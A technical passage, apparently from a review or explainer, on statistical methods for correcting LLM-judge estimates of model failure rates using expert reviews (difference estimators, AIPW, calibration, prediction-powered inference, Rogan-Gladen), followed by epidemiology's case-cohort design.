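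In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same 500 reviews, which introduces a small bias because λ now varies with the sample. Lumley, Shaw and Dai (2011), in *Connections between Survey Calibration Estimators and Semiparametric Models for Incomplete Data*, split the estimator's error into one part due to the residuals and another due to error in the estimated slope. The slope part is the product of two small errors, one in the slope and one in the sample's average score, so it shrinks faster than the residual part as the sample grows. They stress that the method doesn't require verdicts to follow a straight line. The regression line only serves to make the residuals smaller.

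With few reviews, estimating λ can add more error than it removes. Song and colleagues report a result by Mani and others that, for normally distributed data, tuning λ helps only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of reviews. That threshold is 0.04 for 500 reviews and 0.24 for 20. The correlation in the running example is 0.66.

The gain depends on how well the cheap measurement predicts the expensive one. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, predicted answers to 83 questions in two American surveys from background information also available in a much larger census file. For estimating averages, using models trained on survey data was equivalent to adding about 7–12% more respondents, and the gains from language models were smaller. A survey of n respondents has an effective sample size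 of about n/(1 − R²), so an R-squared of 0.10 implies a gain of 11%. Wei and Zhu's models used only the respondents' characteristics, whereas a judge reads the output it grades, so evaluators may reasonably hope for a higher R-squared.

### Augmented weighting when inclusion probabilities differ

If experts review outputs at unequal rates, each residual needs its design weight. Write mᵢ for a prediction of output i's verdict from phase-one information, which can be the judge score itself or something calculated from it. The estimator becomes

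θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [RᵢYᵢ/πᵢ + (1 − Rᵢ/πᵢ) × mᵢ]

This is augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). The first term in the bracket is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, and the second is the augmentation. An unreviewed output contributes its prediction, mᵢ, and a reviewed output with a weight of 38 contributes 38Yᵢ − 37mᵢ. Over repeated draws, Rᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, so the augmentation averages zero. Each output therefore contributes its true verdict on average, even if its prediction is poor.

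The same formula, rearranged, is a difference estimator with weights:

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ + (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ

When outputs enter phase two by independent coin flips, its variance is

Var(θ̂) = (1/N²) × Σ (Yᵢ − mᵢ)² × (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

so residuals have again replaced verdicts in the formula for weighting alone.

With coin flips at the earlier rates, 1/2 for flagged outputs and 1/38 for unflagged ones, weighting alone gives a standard error of 0.62 points. Using the judge's scores as the predictions lowers it to 0.61 points. Using each group's failure rate instead, 0.60 for flagged outputs and 0.01 for unflagged ones, lowers it to 0.60 points. The gains are small because the flag doesn't distinguish the 95 missed failures from other unflagged outputs.

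In the 250/250 design, adding the flags to the estimate does not change it. The evaluator already used the flags to choose the sample, so the weighted count of flagged outputs, 2 × 250 = 500, matches the count in the full set and there is no imbalance to correct. A finer score could still help, because outputs within each group differ.

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) introduced this class of estimators in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, for studies in which some measurements are missing, by design or by accident. They proved that every estimator in a broad family behaves, in large samples, like some member of their class. The best member has the lowest variance possible without extra assumptions. For a failure rate, the best member sets mᵢ to the true probability of failure given everything known from phase one. That probability is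 unknown, so analysts estimate it.

Statisticians also value AIPW because it is doubly robust, meaning that in large samples it gives the right answer if either the inclusion probabilities or the predictions are correct. The proof above covers the case where the probabilities are correct. If the predictions are correct instead, the residuals average zero among outputs with the same phase-one data, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. An evaluator who drew the sample knows the probabilities and so already has the first guarantee. The second guarantee is useful mainly when something goes wrong, for example when experts skip some of the outputs sent to them.

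### Changing the weights instead

The evaluator can also leave the verdicts alone and adjust their weights. In the sample with 30 flagged outputs, every reviewed output has a design weight of 20. The weighted sample therefore contains 600 flagged outputs, but the evaluator knows that there are 500. Lowering the weight of the flagged outputs to 500/30 = 16.7 and raising that of the others to 9,500/470 = 20.2 puts this right. The estimated number of failures is then

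18 × 16.7 + 5 × 20.2 ≈ 401

or 4.01%, exactly what the regression estimator gave.

This is weight calibration. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, set out the general method, whose better-known journal version followed in 1992. The analyst looks for new weights wᵢ that are as close as possible to the design weights dᵢ = 1/πᵢ but reproduce totals that the analyst already knows. With judge scores, the conditions are that, over the reviewed outputs,

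Σ wᵢ = N and Σ wᵢŶᵢ = the total of all N judge scores

Choosing the new weights wᵢ to minimize their squared distance from the old weights dᵢ, Σ (wᵢ − dᵢ)²/dᵢ, gives the regression estimator. Other distance measures give slightly different weights, but Deville and Särndal proved that the resulting estimators all have the same variance in large samples, so the analyst can choose for convenience. The squared distance can produce negative weights, which are hard to explain. Classical raking keeps weights positive but occasionally makes some very large. A third version keeps each new weight between chosen multiples of the old one.

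Calibration can make an estimate more precise even though it changes design weights that are known and correct. Those weights are correct on average over all possible samples, but the evaluator has only one sample and can see that it contains too many flagged outputs. Lumley and colleagues explain the gain by splitting the weighted estimate into a weighted total of residuals and a weighted total of predictions. Calibration leaves the first part unchanged and replaces the second with its known value. Adjusting the weights introduces some error, but in large samples it introduces less than it removes. A bad judge does little harm, because calibrating on meaningless scores shifts the weights only slightly and in a way unrelated to the verdicts.

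Calibrated weights depend on the scores and the design but not on the verdicts, so the evaluator can compute them once and use them for every question that the experts answered. Calibration can also match several sets of totals. For example, an evaluator who knows each output's topic and language could match the number of outputs in every combination of the two. If some combinations contain no reviewed outputs, the evaluator can rake instead, matching the totals for each topic and each language separately.

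For a regression coefficient, the best variable to calibrate on is a prediction of each unit's influence function, which measures how much the unit moves the coefficient. Lumley and colleagues showed that calibrating on these predictions gives the same estimators as the best members of the AIPW class. Survey statisticians and biostatisticians had mostly developed the two methods without citing each other.

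### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers derived the same formulas in a different way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, considered scientists who have a few accurate measurements and many predictions from a model they have no reason to trust. For an average, their estimator is the mean prediction plus a "rectifier", the mean error of the predictions on the labelled data. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a tuning coefficient because the original method could be less precise than using the labels alone.

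Mozer's proof that these are old estimators consists of writing the formulas side by side. The PPI estimator of a mean is

(1/N) × Σ Ŷᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

with the second sum over the labelled units, and this is the difference estimator, term by term. PPI++ is

(1/n) × Σ Yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) × Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/n) × Σ Ŷᵢ]

where the sums divided by n cover only the labelled units. The generalized regression estimator of survey sampling is the same expression with the estimated regression slope in place of λ, and the λ that minimises the variance is that slope. PPI's central promise, that inference is valid however bad the predictions, is what survey statisticians call design consistency.

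The best λ in *PPI++* differs from the slope only because of notation. *PPI++* divides the slope by 1 + n/N, where N counts only the unlabelled units. In the running example this gives 0.59 × 0.95 = 0.56. That λ multiplies the gap between unreviewed and reviewed outputs, which is 1/0.95 times the gap between all outputs and reviewed ones, so the estimate is the same.

Mozer writes that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged the equivalence. The original PPI paper does state it, calling its estimator of a mean "the difference estimator" in a sentence on related work. *PPI++* discusses AIPW, treating it as the special case λ = 1/(1 + n/N), but dismisses survey methods as "limited to simple estimands" and says they do not use machine learning. That is too strong, since Riaño (2026), in *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample*, lists survey estimators built on regression trees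 and random forests, and Lumley and colleagues had applied calibration to several kinds of regression by 2011.

Survey statisticians usually estimate a quantity for the N outputs themselves, whereas PPI is usually used to estimate it for the wider population the outputs came from. As with expert verdicts alone, the choice makes little difference in the running example. Estimating for the population raises the standard error from 0.75 to 0.77 points for the difference estimator and from 0.64 to 0.67 for the regression estimator.

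PPI's main contribution is a general recipe for quantities other than averages. Suppose that experts and a judge both grade outputs from 0 to 100, and the evaluator wants the experts' median grade. For any candidate value, say 60, the evaluator finds the share of all judge scores at or below 60, perhaps 52%. Among the reviewed outputs, 51% of judge scores and 47% of expert grades are at or below 60, so the corrected share is 52 − (51 − 47) = 48%. The confidence interval for the median contains every candidate whose corrected share is close enough to 50%, given the sampling error. The same idea works for any quantity that minimises an average convex loss, including the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions.

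For some of those quantities, the original method had to test every point on a grid of candidates, which is impractical for a logistic regression with more than two or three coefficients. *PPI++*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, replaced the grid with a single estimate and an ordinary confidence interval, and they published software for it. Zou and colleagues later extended the approach to almost any standard estimator, including those for a classifier's true and false positive rates. They showed that PPI usually doesn't reach the lowest possible variance, because that would require a model that perfectly predicts the average outcome for every kind of unit. They still recommend PPI because it is easy to compute. An efficient AIPW estimator takes more mathematical work for each new quantity and may do no better in a sample of realistic size.

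In the *PPI++* simulations, the true values had a variance of 1, and the predictions were the true values plus random noise. When the noise also had a variance of 1, the best λ was about one half. The formulas above imply that plain PPI is then no better than using the labels alone, while tuning halves the variance. When the noise had a variance of 4, plain PPI had about four times the variance of the labels alone, while tuned PPI had about a fifth less variance than the labels alone.

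Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, applied PPI to search engines, with a language model judging whether each result is relevant. They estimated the share of the top few results that are relevant. Because this share is measured per query but people judged individual documents, they extended PPI to combine the two levels. They report that the extended method corrected the language model's bias and reduced the variance with as few as 100 queries annotated by people, alongside 10,000 unlabelled examples.

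### Comparing two models needs two corrections

Evaluators often want to know which of two models fails less often. Pooling all the expert reviews to estimate the judge's average error, then applying the same correction to both models, biases this comparison. Mozer shows this using the example of a randomized trial in which a language model grades essays from a treated group and a control group.

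Let δ be the average of Y − Ŷ for one model's outputs. Call the model in the running example A. The judge estimates its failure rate at 5.00%, but the true rate is 3.95%, so δ is −1.05 points. Suppose model B words its bad advice more tactfully, so the judge misses more of its failures. The judge estimates model B's failure rate at 4.50%, but the true rate is 4.70%, so δ is +0.20 points. Experts review the same number of outputs from each model.

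| | Judge alone | Pooled correction | Separate corrections | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.00% | 4.575% | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| Model B | 4.50% | 4.075% | 4.70% | 4.70% |
| B minus A | −0.50 points | −0.50 points | +0.75 points | +0.75 points |

The pooled correction subtracts 0.425 points from both models, so it cancels when the evaluator compares them. What remains is the judge's own comparison, which here favours the worse model. The bias in B minus A is

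δ(A) − δ(B) = −1.05 − 0.20 = −1.25 points

and it stays the same however many outputs the experts read. More reviews only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

Mozer also considers an analyst who makes no correction and uses expert verdicts where they exist and judge scores elsewhere. Mozer describes the resulting bias as even larger. But when experts review both groups at the same rate, the formula in the paper gives a smaller bias, equal to the pooled bias multiplied by the share of outputs that experts did not read. With 5% reviewed, it would be −1.19 points instead of −1.25.

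Estimating the judge's error separately for each model fixes this. The two models can share a tuning coefficient, because the regression estimator is unbiased for any λ, but the residuals must be computed separately for each. This makes the comparison less precise. With 500 reviews per model, and residuals that vary about as much for B as for A, the difference estimator would give the difference between the models a standard error of about 1.06 points, which is too large to detect a true difference of 0.75. If both models answered the same prompts, experts could read both answers to each sampled prompt, which reduces the standard error when the judge tends to make the same mistakes on both.

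The same bias affects comparisons between languages, topics or types of user whenever the judge's average error differs between them. Survey statisticians routinely estimate within subgroups, but Mozer finds that the PPI literature rarely advises this. One warning sign is that the average residual among reviewed outputs clearly differs between the groups.

### Labels that have already trained the judge

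Expert verdicts are scarce, so an evaluator may want to use the same ones to improve the judge and then to correct its scores. But a judge fitted to 500 verdicts makes fewer mistakes on those 500 outputs than on the rest.

In the extreme case, the judge memorises the verdicts. Its residuals on the reviewed outputs are then all zero, so the correction and the reported standard error are also zero. If its error rates on the 9,500 unreviewed outputs match those of the running example, it will still overstate their failure rate, and the evaluator will report about 4.95%.

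Song and colleagues measured this effect in the housing data by estimating four regression coefficients with 90% confidence intervals. They trained the prediction model on 1,000 outside records and the same 1,000 labelled records they used for the correction. The intervals contained the true value only 47%, 51% and 54% of the time for three of the coefficients, and 88% of the time for the fourth. The intervals were about a third as wide as those from labels alone. When the model was trained only on the outside records, coverage was close to 90%. Reusing the labels did little damage when there were 23,000 outside records, because the labelled records were then a small part of the training data.

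Estimating λ from the same reviews also reuses the verdicts, but a single coefficient can't overfit much to 500 of them. Riaño likewise says that reuse is harmless for simple, stable models but makes the usual formula understate the variance for flexible ones.

The simplest safe approach is to split the verdicts, using 250 to improve the judge and 250 to correct its scores. Halving the verdicts used for correction would raise the difference estimator's standard error from 0.75 to 1.07 points, unless the extra training made the judge much better.

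Cross-fitting avoids most of this loss. The evaluator randomly divides the 500 reviewed outputs into, say, five groups of 100 and trains a judge on four of them. That judge scores the remaining 100 outputs and all the unreviewed ones, which gives a corrected estimate from outputs that were not used to train it. The evaluator repeats this with each group held out in turn and averages the five estimates. Each verdict therefore helps train four of the judges and correct the scores of the fifth. Machine-learning researchers call this Cross-PPI.

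Cross-fitting keeps intervals valid but does not guarantee that they will be narrower than those from labels alone. In the housing data, Song and colleagues found that Cross-PPI's intervals were sometimes wider when the model had only three weak predictors, and much narrower once they added a strong one. They suggest adding a tuning coefficient, as in PPI++.

It is also expensive if training a judge is expensive, and many evaluators will train only one. Riaño argues that the published standard error should then describe that single judge, whereas existing methods describe something else. Some average the estimate over many random training sets, and cross-fitting combines several complementary splits. Another approach computes the variance exactly, but so far it has been worked out in detail only for linear models in one sampling design.

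Riaño treats the training set as an extra phase of sampling, drawn at random from the reviewed units, and splits the variance in two:

total variance = variance from drawing the reviewed sample + average variance from drawing the training set within it

The analyst estimates the second part by redrawing the training set at least twice, retraining the model each time and measuring how much the estimate changes. This adds training runs but doesn't change the reported estimate. In Riaño's simulations, including this variance restored much of the coverage that ordinary intervals had lost. The remaining shortfall came from bias in the estimate, because the correction still included the training units.

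An evaluator can create the same dependence without training anything. Someone who tries ten grading prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 500 verdicts has fitted the judge to those verdicts. Riaño warns that retraining the chosen model afterwards does not remove the dependence, and the theory does not cover this case. With cross-fitting, the evaluator would have to choose the prompt again within each set of training groups. It is easier to choose the prompt using older verdicts and keep the new ones for the correction.

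## Correcting by the judge's error rates instead

Residual correction measures how far the judge's scores are from expert verdicts on a sample of the outputs being evaluated. Epidemiologists often use a screening test's known error rates instead, working backwards from the share of people who test positive to estimate how common a disease is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave the formula, and evaluators now apply it to LLM judges.

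If a fraction θ of outputs fail, the judge flags some of those failures and also flags some acceptable outputs by mistake. The flagged share p is therefore

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the judge flags 5% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 300/395 = 0.7595 and a specificity of 9,405/9,605 = 0.9792. The formula gives 0.0292/0.7387 = 3.95%, which is the true rate.

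The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often. In the second case the formula divides by zero, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the flagged share contains no information about the true rate.

### A small error in specificity

Suppose the evaluator hasn't measured this judge's specificity and uses a figure from another study. The sensitivity figure is correct, and the judge still flags 5% of outputs.

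| Specificity used | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.3% |
| 0.979 (correct) | 3.95% |
| 0.97 | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 0% |

Using a specificity of 0.99, only about one percentage point too high, makes the corrected estimate less accurate than the judge's raw 5.0%. Any specificity below 0.95 gives a negative failure rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Using 0.66 instead of 0.76 would raise the estimate only to 4.6%. Specificity matters more because acceptable outputs outnumber failures by 24 to 1, so a small change in the false-alarm rate accounts for many flags.

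*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula on a large scale. The judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 61/70, or 87.1%, and its specificity was 91/94, or 96.8%. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, and list as a limitation that this assumes the rates are constant across all of them. The specificity is based on three errors in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. If the judge called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected share could be from about 1% to 11%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals by resampling both error rates.

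The formula also fails if the judge flags nothing, because with p = 0 the estimate is zero or negative whatever the error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the automated judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

### What has to carry over

If experts review a random sample of the outputs of interest, their measurements also apply to the rest, apart from sampling error. But sometimes the reviewed outputs come from elsewhere, such as an earlier model or a purpose-built test set. Each method then requires different quantities to be the same in both sets of outputs: the judge's sensitivity and specificity for Rogan-Gladen, the judge's average error for the difference estimator, and the failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs for an estimate built from those rates.

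The next table applies exact measurements from the running example to a new model whose outputs no expert has read.

| New model | Truth | Judge alone | Rogan-Gladen | Difference estimator | Failure rates by flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails more often, judge's error rates unchanged | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Fails equally often, judge's specificity falls to 96% | 3.95% | 6.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

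When failures become more common, a flag is more likely to be right. In the first row, 80% of flagged outputs fail, so the old figure of 60% is too low. Rogan-Gladen doesn't use that figure and gives the right answer. In the second row, every method gives a wrong answer, and Rogan-Gladen is further off than the other two corrections.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how the methods are related. Each can start from the old experts' average and adjust it for the change in the flagged share:

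θ̂ = old expert average + λ × (new flagged share − old flagged share)

The difference estimator sets λ to 1, and the regression estimator sets it to 0.59 in the running example. If only the judge's error rates carry over to another model, the estimate for that model is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which is 1.35 here. With that value, the formula becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator. So the coefficient that gives the most precise estimate for one model can be far from the one needed for an unbiased estimate for another.

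Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. They argue that evaluators collect expert labels once, at some expense, and then reuse them on new batches where the failure rate differs but the judge and its instructions stay the same. In their simulations, the true accuracy was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Of the corrections they compared, which included PPI, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

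Those simulations held the judge's error rates constant, which is the assumption in doubt. Sensitivity depends on the failures as well as the judge. If a judge catches most blatant failures and few subtle ones, its sensitivity will fall when a developer fixes the blatant ones, even though the judge hasn't changed. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* likewise says that, for medical tests, the formula needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy in the application at hand.

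Fiedler tested whether a judge's error rates carry over between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Rogan-Gladen with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, with separate expert labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 15 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points still missed the true difference.

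Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before using shared error rates, but this check can miss a problem. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared rates still gave Qwen a clear lead under both judges.

Rogan-Gladen is therefore most useful when experts can't read the outputs of interest, perhaps because users' conversations are confidential, but there is good reason to think the judge's error rates match those on a labelled set. Residual correction can be used whenever experts can read a random sample of current outputs.

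The labelled set must also give unbiased error rates. In a set of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs, the uncorrected sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 71.2% would produce an estimated failure rate of minus 34%.

### Precision when experts review a random sample

An evaluator with 500 random expert reviews can use them either to estimate the judge's error rates or to correct its scores directly. Both approaches are then valid in large samples, but the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which uses the error rates, is less precise. Its standard error in the running example is 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.85 for expert verdicts alone, 0.75 for the difference estimator and 0.64 for the regression estimator.

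When judge scores are plentiful, the variance of Rogan-Gladen is approximately

(1 − n/N)/n × Var(Y) × (1 − R²)/R²

The regression estimator's variance has the same formula, but without the division by R². With an R² of 0.44, Rogan-Gladen therefore needs about 2.3 times as many reviews to be as precise. Rogan-Gladen is more precise than the expert verdicts alone only if R² is above one half. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition in terms of sensitivity, specificity and the true rate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

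In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen if the judge is better than chance but imperfect, and the same variance if the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, no standard method has a lower large-sample variance than PPI++ without extra assumptions.

The simulations used 2,000 outputs, true rates from 10% to 90%, judges with sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%, and human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of outputs. Each setting was repeated 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from the judge's raw average usually contained the true rate much less than 90% of the time. Intervals from all the corrected methods contained it about 90% of the time, although Rogan-Gladen's tended to contain it more often than that. When sensitivity and specificity were 60%, Rogan-Gladen's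 intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With only 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was also noticeably biased, because a handful of labelled failures is too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely.

Chen and colleagues then used 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena for each of three pairs of models. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known, had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

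| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of interval for win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals give almost no information about it. The judges were poor at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 known votes alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so even PPI++ apparently gained nothing from the judges.

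Chen and colleagues always drew the labelled outputs at random from the population they wanted to measure, and they left labelled outputs from a different population to future work, so their results don't contradict Lee and colleagues' argument for Rogan-Gladen.

### Testing whether a model is safe enough

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship between flags and failures to build a hypothesis test for this. The null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, and the test certifies the model only if the judge flags few enough outputs.

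Suppose the limit is 6%. The running example's judge would flag 2.08% + 0.7387 × 6% = 6.5% of the outputs of a model that fails exactly 6% of the time. If the judge's error rates are known and it judges 9,500 outputs, a test at the 5% level would certify any model with less than 6.1% flagged. If the error rates are estimated from 500 random expert reviews, which contain only about 20 failures, the test must allow for error in the estimates, and the cut-off falls to about 5.1%. The model in the example, with 5.0% flagged, only just passes.

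Feng and colleagues also derive when their test is more likely than a test on the human labels alone to certify a safe model. At this limit, the judge in the example would need a J² above 0.93, but its J² is 0.55, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and run the test on the 500 expert verdicts alone.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on simulated data, two sets of toxic or hateful comments, and SafeRLHF, a set of model answers with human safety labels. The tests kept the rate of wrongly certifying unsafe models near the intended 5%. With good judges, their test certified more safe models than human labels alone did, but PPI usually certified even more. Neither did as well as a test given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues thus agree with Chen and colleagues about precision, but accept some loss of precision because their method shows the evaluator how the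 judge errs.

The paper describes the 5% guarantee as holding in finite samples, but its theorem adds error terms that shrink only with the square root of the numbers of labelled failures and labelled acceptable outputs. The guarantee is therefore approximate and, as the paper acknowledges, may be less accurate when failures are rare.

### Error rates known only within bounds

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Noisy but Valid*, tries to gain precision by considering only judge error rates within chosen bounds. It uses maximum likelihood, which finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the observed verdicts and flags most probable. Without the bounds, this method has the same large-sample variance as PPI++.

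In their experiments, the bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the same human labels, not from outside knowledge, so they often exclude the true error rates. In the running example's sample with 30 flagged outputs, the bounds would be about 66% to 85% for sensitivity and 1.9% to 3.6% for the false-positive rate. The unconstrained solution already lies inside both, so the estimate stays at 4.0%. The bounds change the estimate only in less typical samples, where they make it less extreme but add some bias.

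On the toxic comments and SafeRLHF, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly the reduction expected from collecting 10% more human labels. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately in each group reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. The gains were largest when there were few labels. Shen and colleagues measured mean squared error, not the coverage of confidence intervals, so an evaluator who needs a trustworthy interval has less reason to switch from PPI++. Their theory covers error rates fixed at single values, not bounds calculated from the labels.

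That theory does show how valuable outside knowledge of the judge's error rates could be. With 500 random reviews, knowing them exactly would cut the standard error in the running example from 0.67 to 0.29 percentage points when estimating the model's behaviour in general. But assuming a false-positive rate one point too low would bias the estimate upward by about 1.2 points, and collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the bias. A one-point error in sensitivity would cause about one twenty-fourth as much bias. Shen and colleagues therefore stress accurate bounds on the false-positive rate for models that seldom fail.

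## The case-cohort design

The methods described so far estimate how often a model fails. Epidemiologists more often want to know what makes an outcome likely, such as whether children with one type of tumour relapse more often than children with other types. They usually know from medical records who fell ill, but finding out why may require an expensive test on thousands of stored samples. Prentice's case-cohort design lets them test only some of those samples.

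### Every case and a random subcohort

Researchers recruit a cohort, record information that is cheap to collect about everyone, and store blood or tissue. They draw a random subcohort without regard to who will later fall ill. They follow the whole cohort, often for years, to find the cases, the people who have the event of interest. Then they take the expensive measurement on everyone in the subcohort and on every case outside it.

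The subcohort is usually small. *A Review of Published Analyses of Case-Cohort Studies* (Sharp, Poulaliou and colleagues, 2014) examined 32 papers and found that the median subcohort was 4.1% of the cohort. If 100 people in a cohort of 10,000 fall ill, a random sample of that size would include about four of them, while the case-cohort design includes all 100.

Cases therefore make up far more of the sample than of the cohort, and design weights correct for this:

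weight of a case = 1

weight of a non-case = (non-cases in the cohort) / (non-cases in the subcohort)

A case has a weight of 1 even if it is in the subcohort, because the researchers would have measured it anyway. *PPARγ Pro12Ala polymorphism and risk of acute coronary syndrome*, a Danish study of a gene variant and heart disease, used a subcohort of 1,703 from a cohort of 57,053. Each woman without the disease had a weight of 29,289/797, or about 37, and each man without it had a weight of 26,012/906, or about 29.

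Researchers can use these weights in a Cox regression, the standard method for data on how long people go before an event. All but one of the 32 papers that Sharp and colleagues reviewed used some form of Cox regression, and 20 used a weighted version, though not always with these weights. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet had the event have it. In a Cox model with a single yes-or-no characteristic x,

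hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × exp(βx)

so exp(β) is the hazard ratio between people with the characteristic and people without it. Etievant and Gail (2024), in *Cox model inference for relative hazard and pure risk*, give the equation for estimating β from a case-cohort sample:

Σ [xᵢ − x̄(tᵢ)] = 0

The sum runs over the cases, and tᵢ is the time of case i's event. The weights enter through x̄(t):

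x̄(t) = Σ wₖxₖ exp(βxₖ) / Σ wₖ exp(βxₖ)

where both sums run over the sampled people still at risk at time t. This is the share of events at time t that the model expects among people with the characteristic. For example, if 10% of the people at risk have it and the hazard ratio is 4.9, they should account for 0.49/(0.49 + 0.90), or 35%, of the events. The regression looks for the β at which the expected number of such events matches the actual number. Without weights, a characteristic that is common among cases would look too common among the people at risk, and the estimated hazard ratio would be too low.

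Prentice's original weights differ slightly. Everyone has a weight of 1, and a case outside the subcohort joins the comparison only at the time of its own event (Borgan, Goldstein and colleagues, 1998, *Exposure stratified case-cohort designs*). *Case-cohort design in practice* (Kulathinal, Karvanen and colleagues, 2007) cites evidence that the various schemes give similar answers if the subcohort is more than about 15% of the cohort, but that Prentice's may do better when the subcohort is small. Most of the subcohorts that Sharp and colleagues reviewed were well below 15%, so the choice could matter, but three of the 20 papers that used weighted Cox models did not make clear which weights they used.

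### Nested case-control sampling

The main alternative is the nested case-control study. Each time a case occurs, researchers randomly choose one or more controls from the people still at risk at that moment, and the analysis compares each case with its own controls. *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies* points out that this can be inefficient, because a control chosen for one case could also serve as a comparison for cases at many other times. Researchers also must wait for cases before choosing controls, whereas they can start measuring a subcohort as soon as they draw it.

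Simulation results differ on which design is more precise for a single outcome. *Analysis of case-cohort designs* found case-cohort sampling more efficient in a small simulation, but Kulathinal and colleagues cite simulations by Langholz and Thomas in which it was sometimes worse.

The case-cohort design has a clearer advantage when researchers are interested in several outcomes, because one subcohort can serve as the comparison group for all of them. The Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study, or ARIC, followed nearly 16,000 middle-aged people and reused its random samples in this way:

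| Random sample | Groups of cases compared with it |
|---|---|
| 989 people from the first examination | 471 with new coronary heart disease, 237 with peripheral artery disease, 231 with new strokes |
| 936 people from the second examination | 775 with new coronary heart disease, 248 with new strokes |
| 1,062 people from the first examination (DNA studies) | 1,081 with new coronary heart disease, 356 with new strokes |

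For example, the researchers used the 989-person sample's levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in their studies of both heart disease and artery disease.

Kim and Kaplan (2014) show in *Analysis of secondary outcomes in nested case-control study designs* that nested case-control samples can also be reused, by weighting each person by their inclusion probability. But those probabilities depend on when cases of the first disease occurred and who was at risk at the time, whereas the weights for a simple subcohort need only a count of non-cases.

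Kulathinal and colleagues describe how MORGAM, a project that pools studies of heart disease and stroke from several countries, planned a subcohort for several outcomes. Its researchers wanted to be able to define a case in different ways. They made each subcohort twice as large as the number of cases of heart disease or stroke, whichever was more common. One group of 2,282 men had 96 cases of heart disease and 58 strokes, so its subcohort had 192 men. They based this size on a rule from case-control studies that k controls per case give about k/(k + 1) of the efficiency of unlimited controls. Two controls per case give 67%, and five give only 83%. Because most cases were older people, the researchers also gave older people a higher chance of selection, and they recorded those chances.

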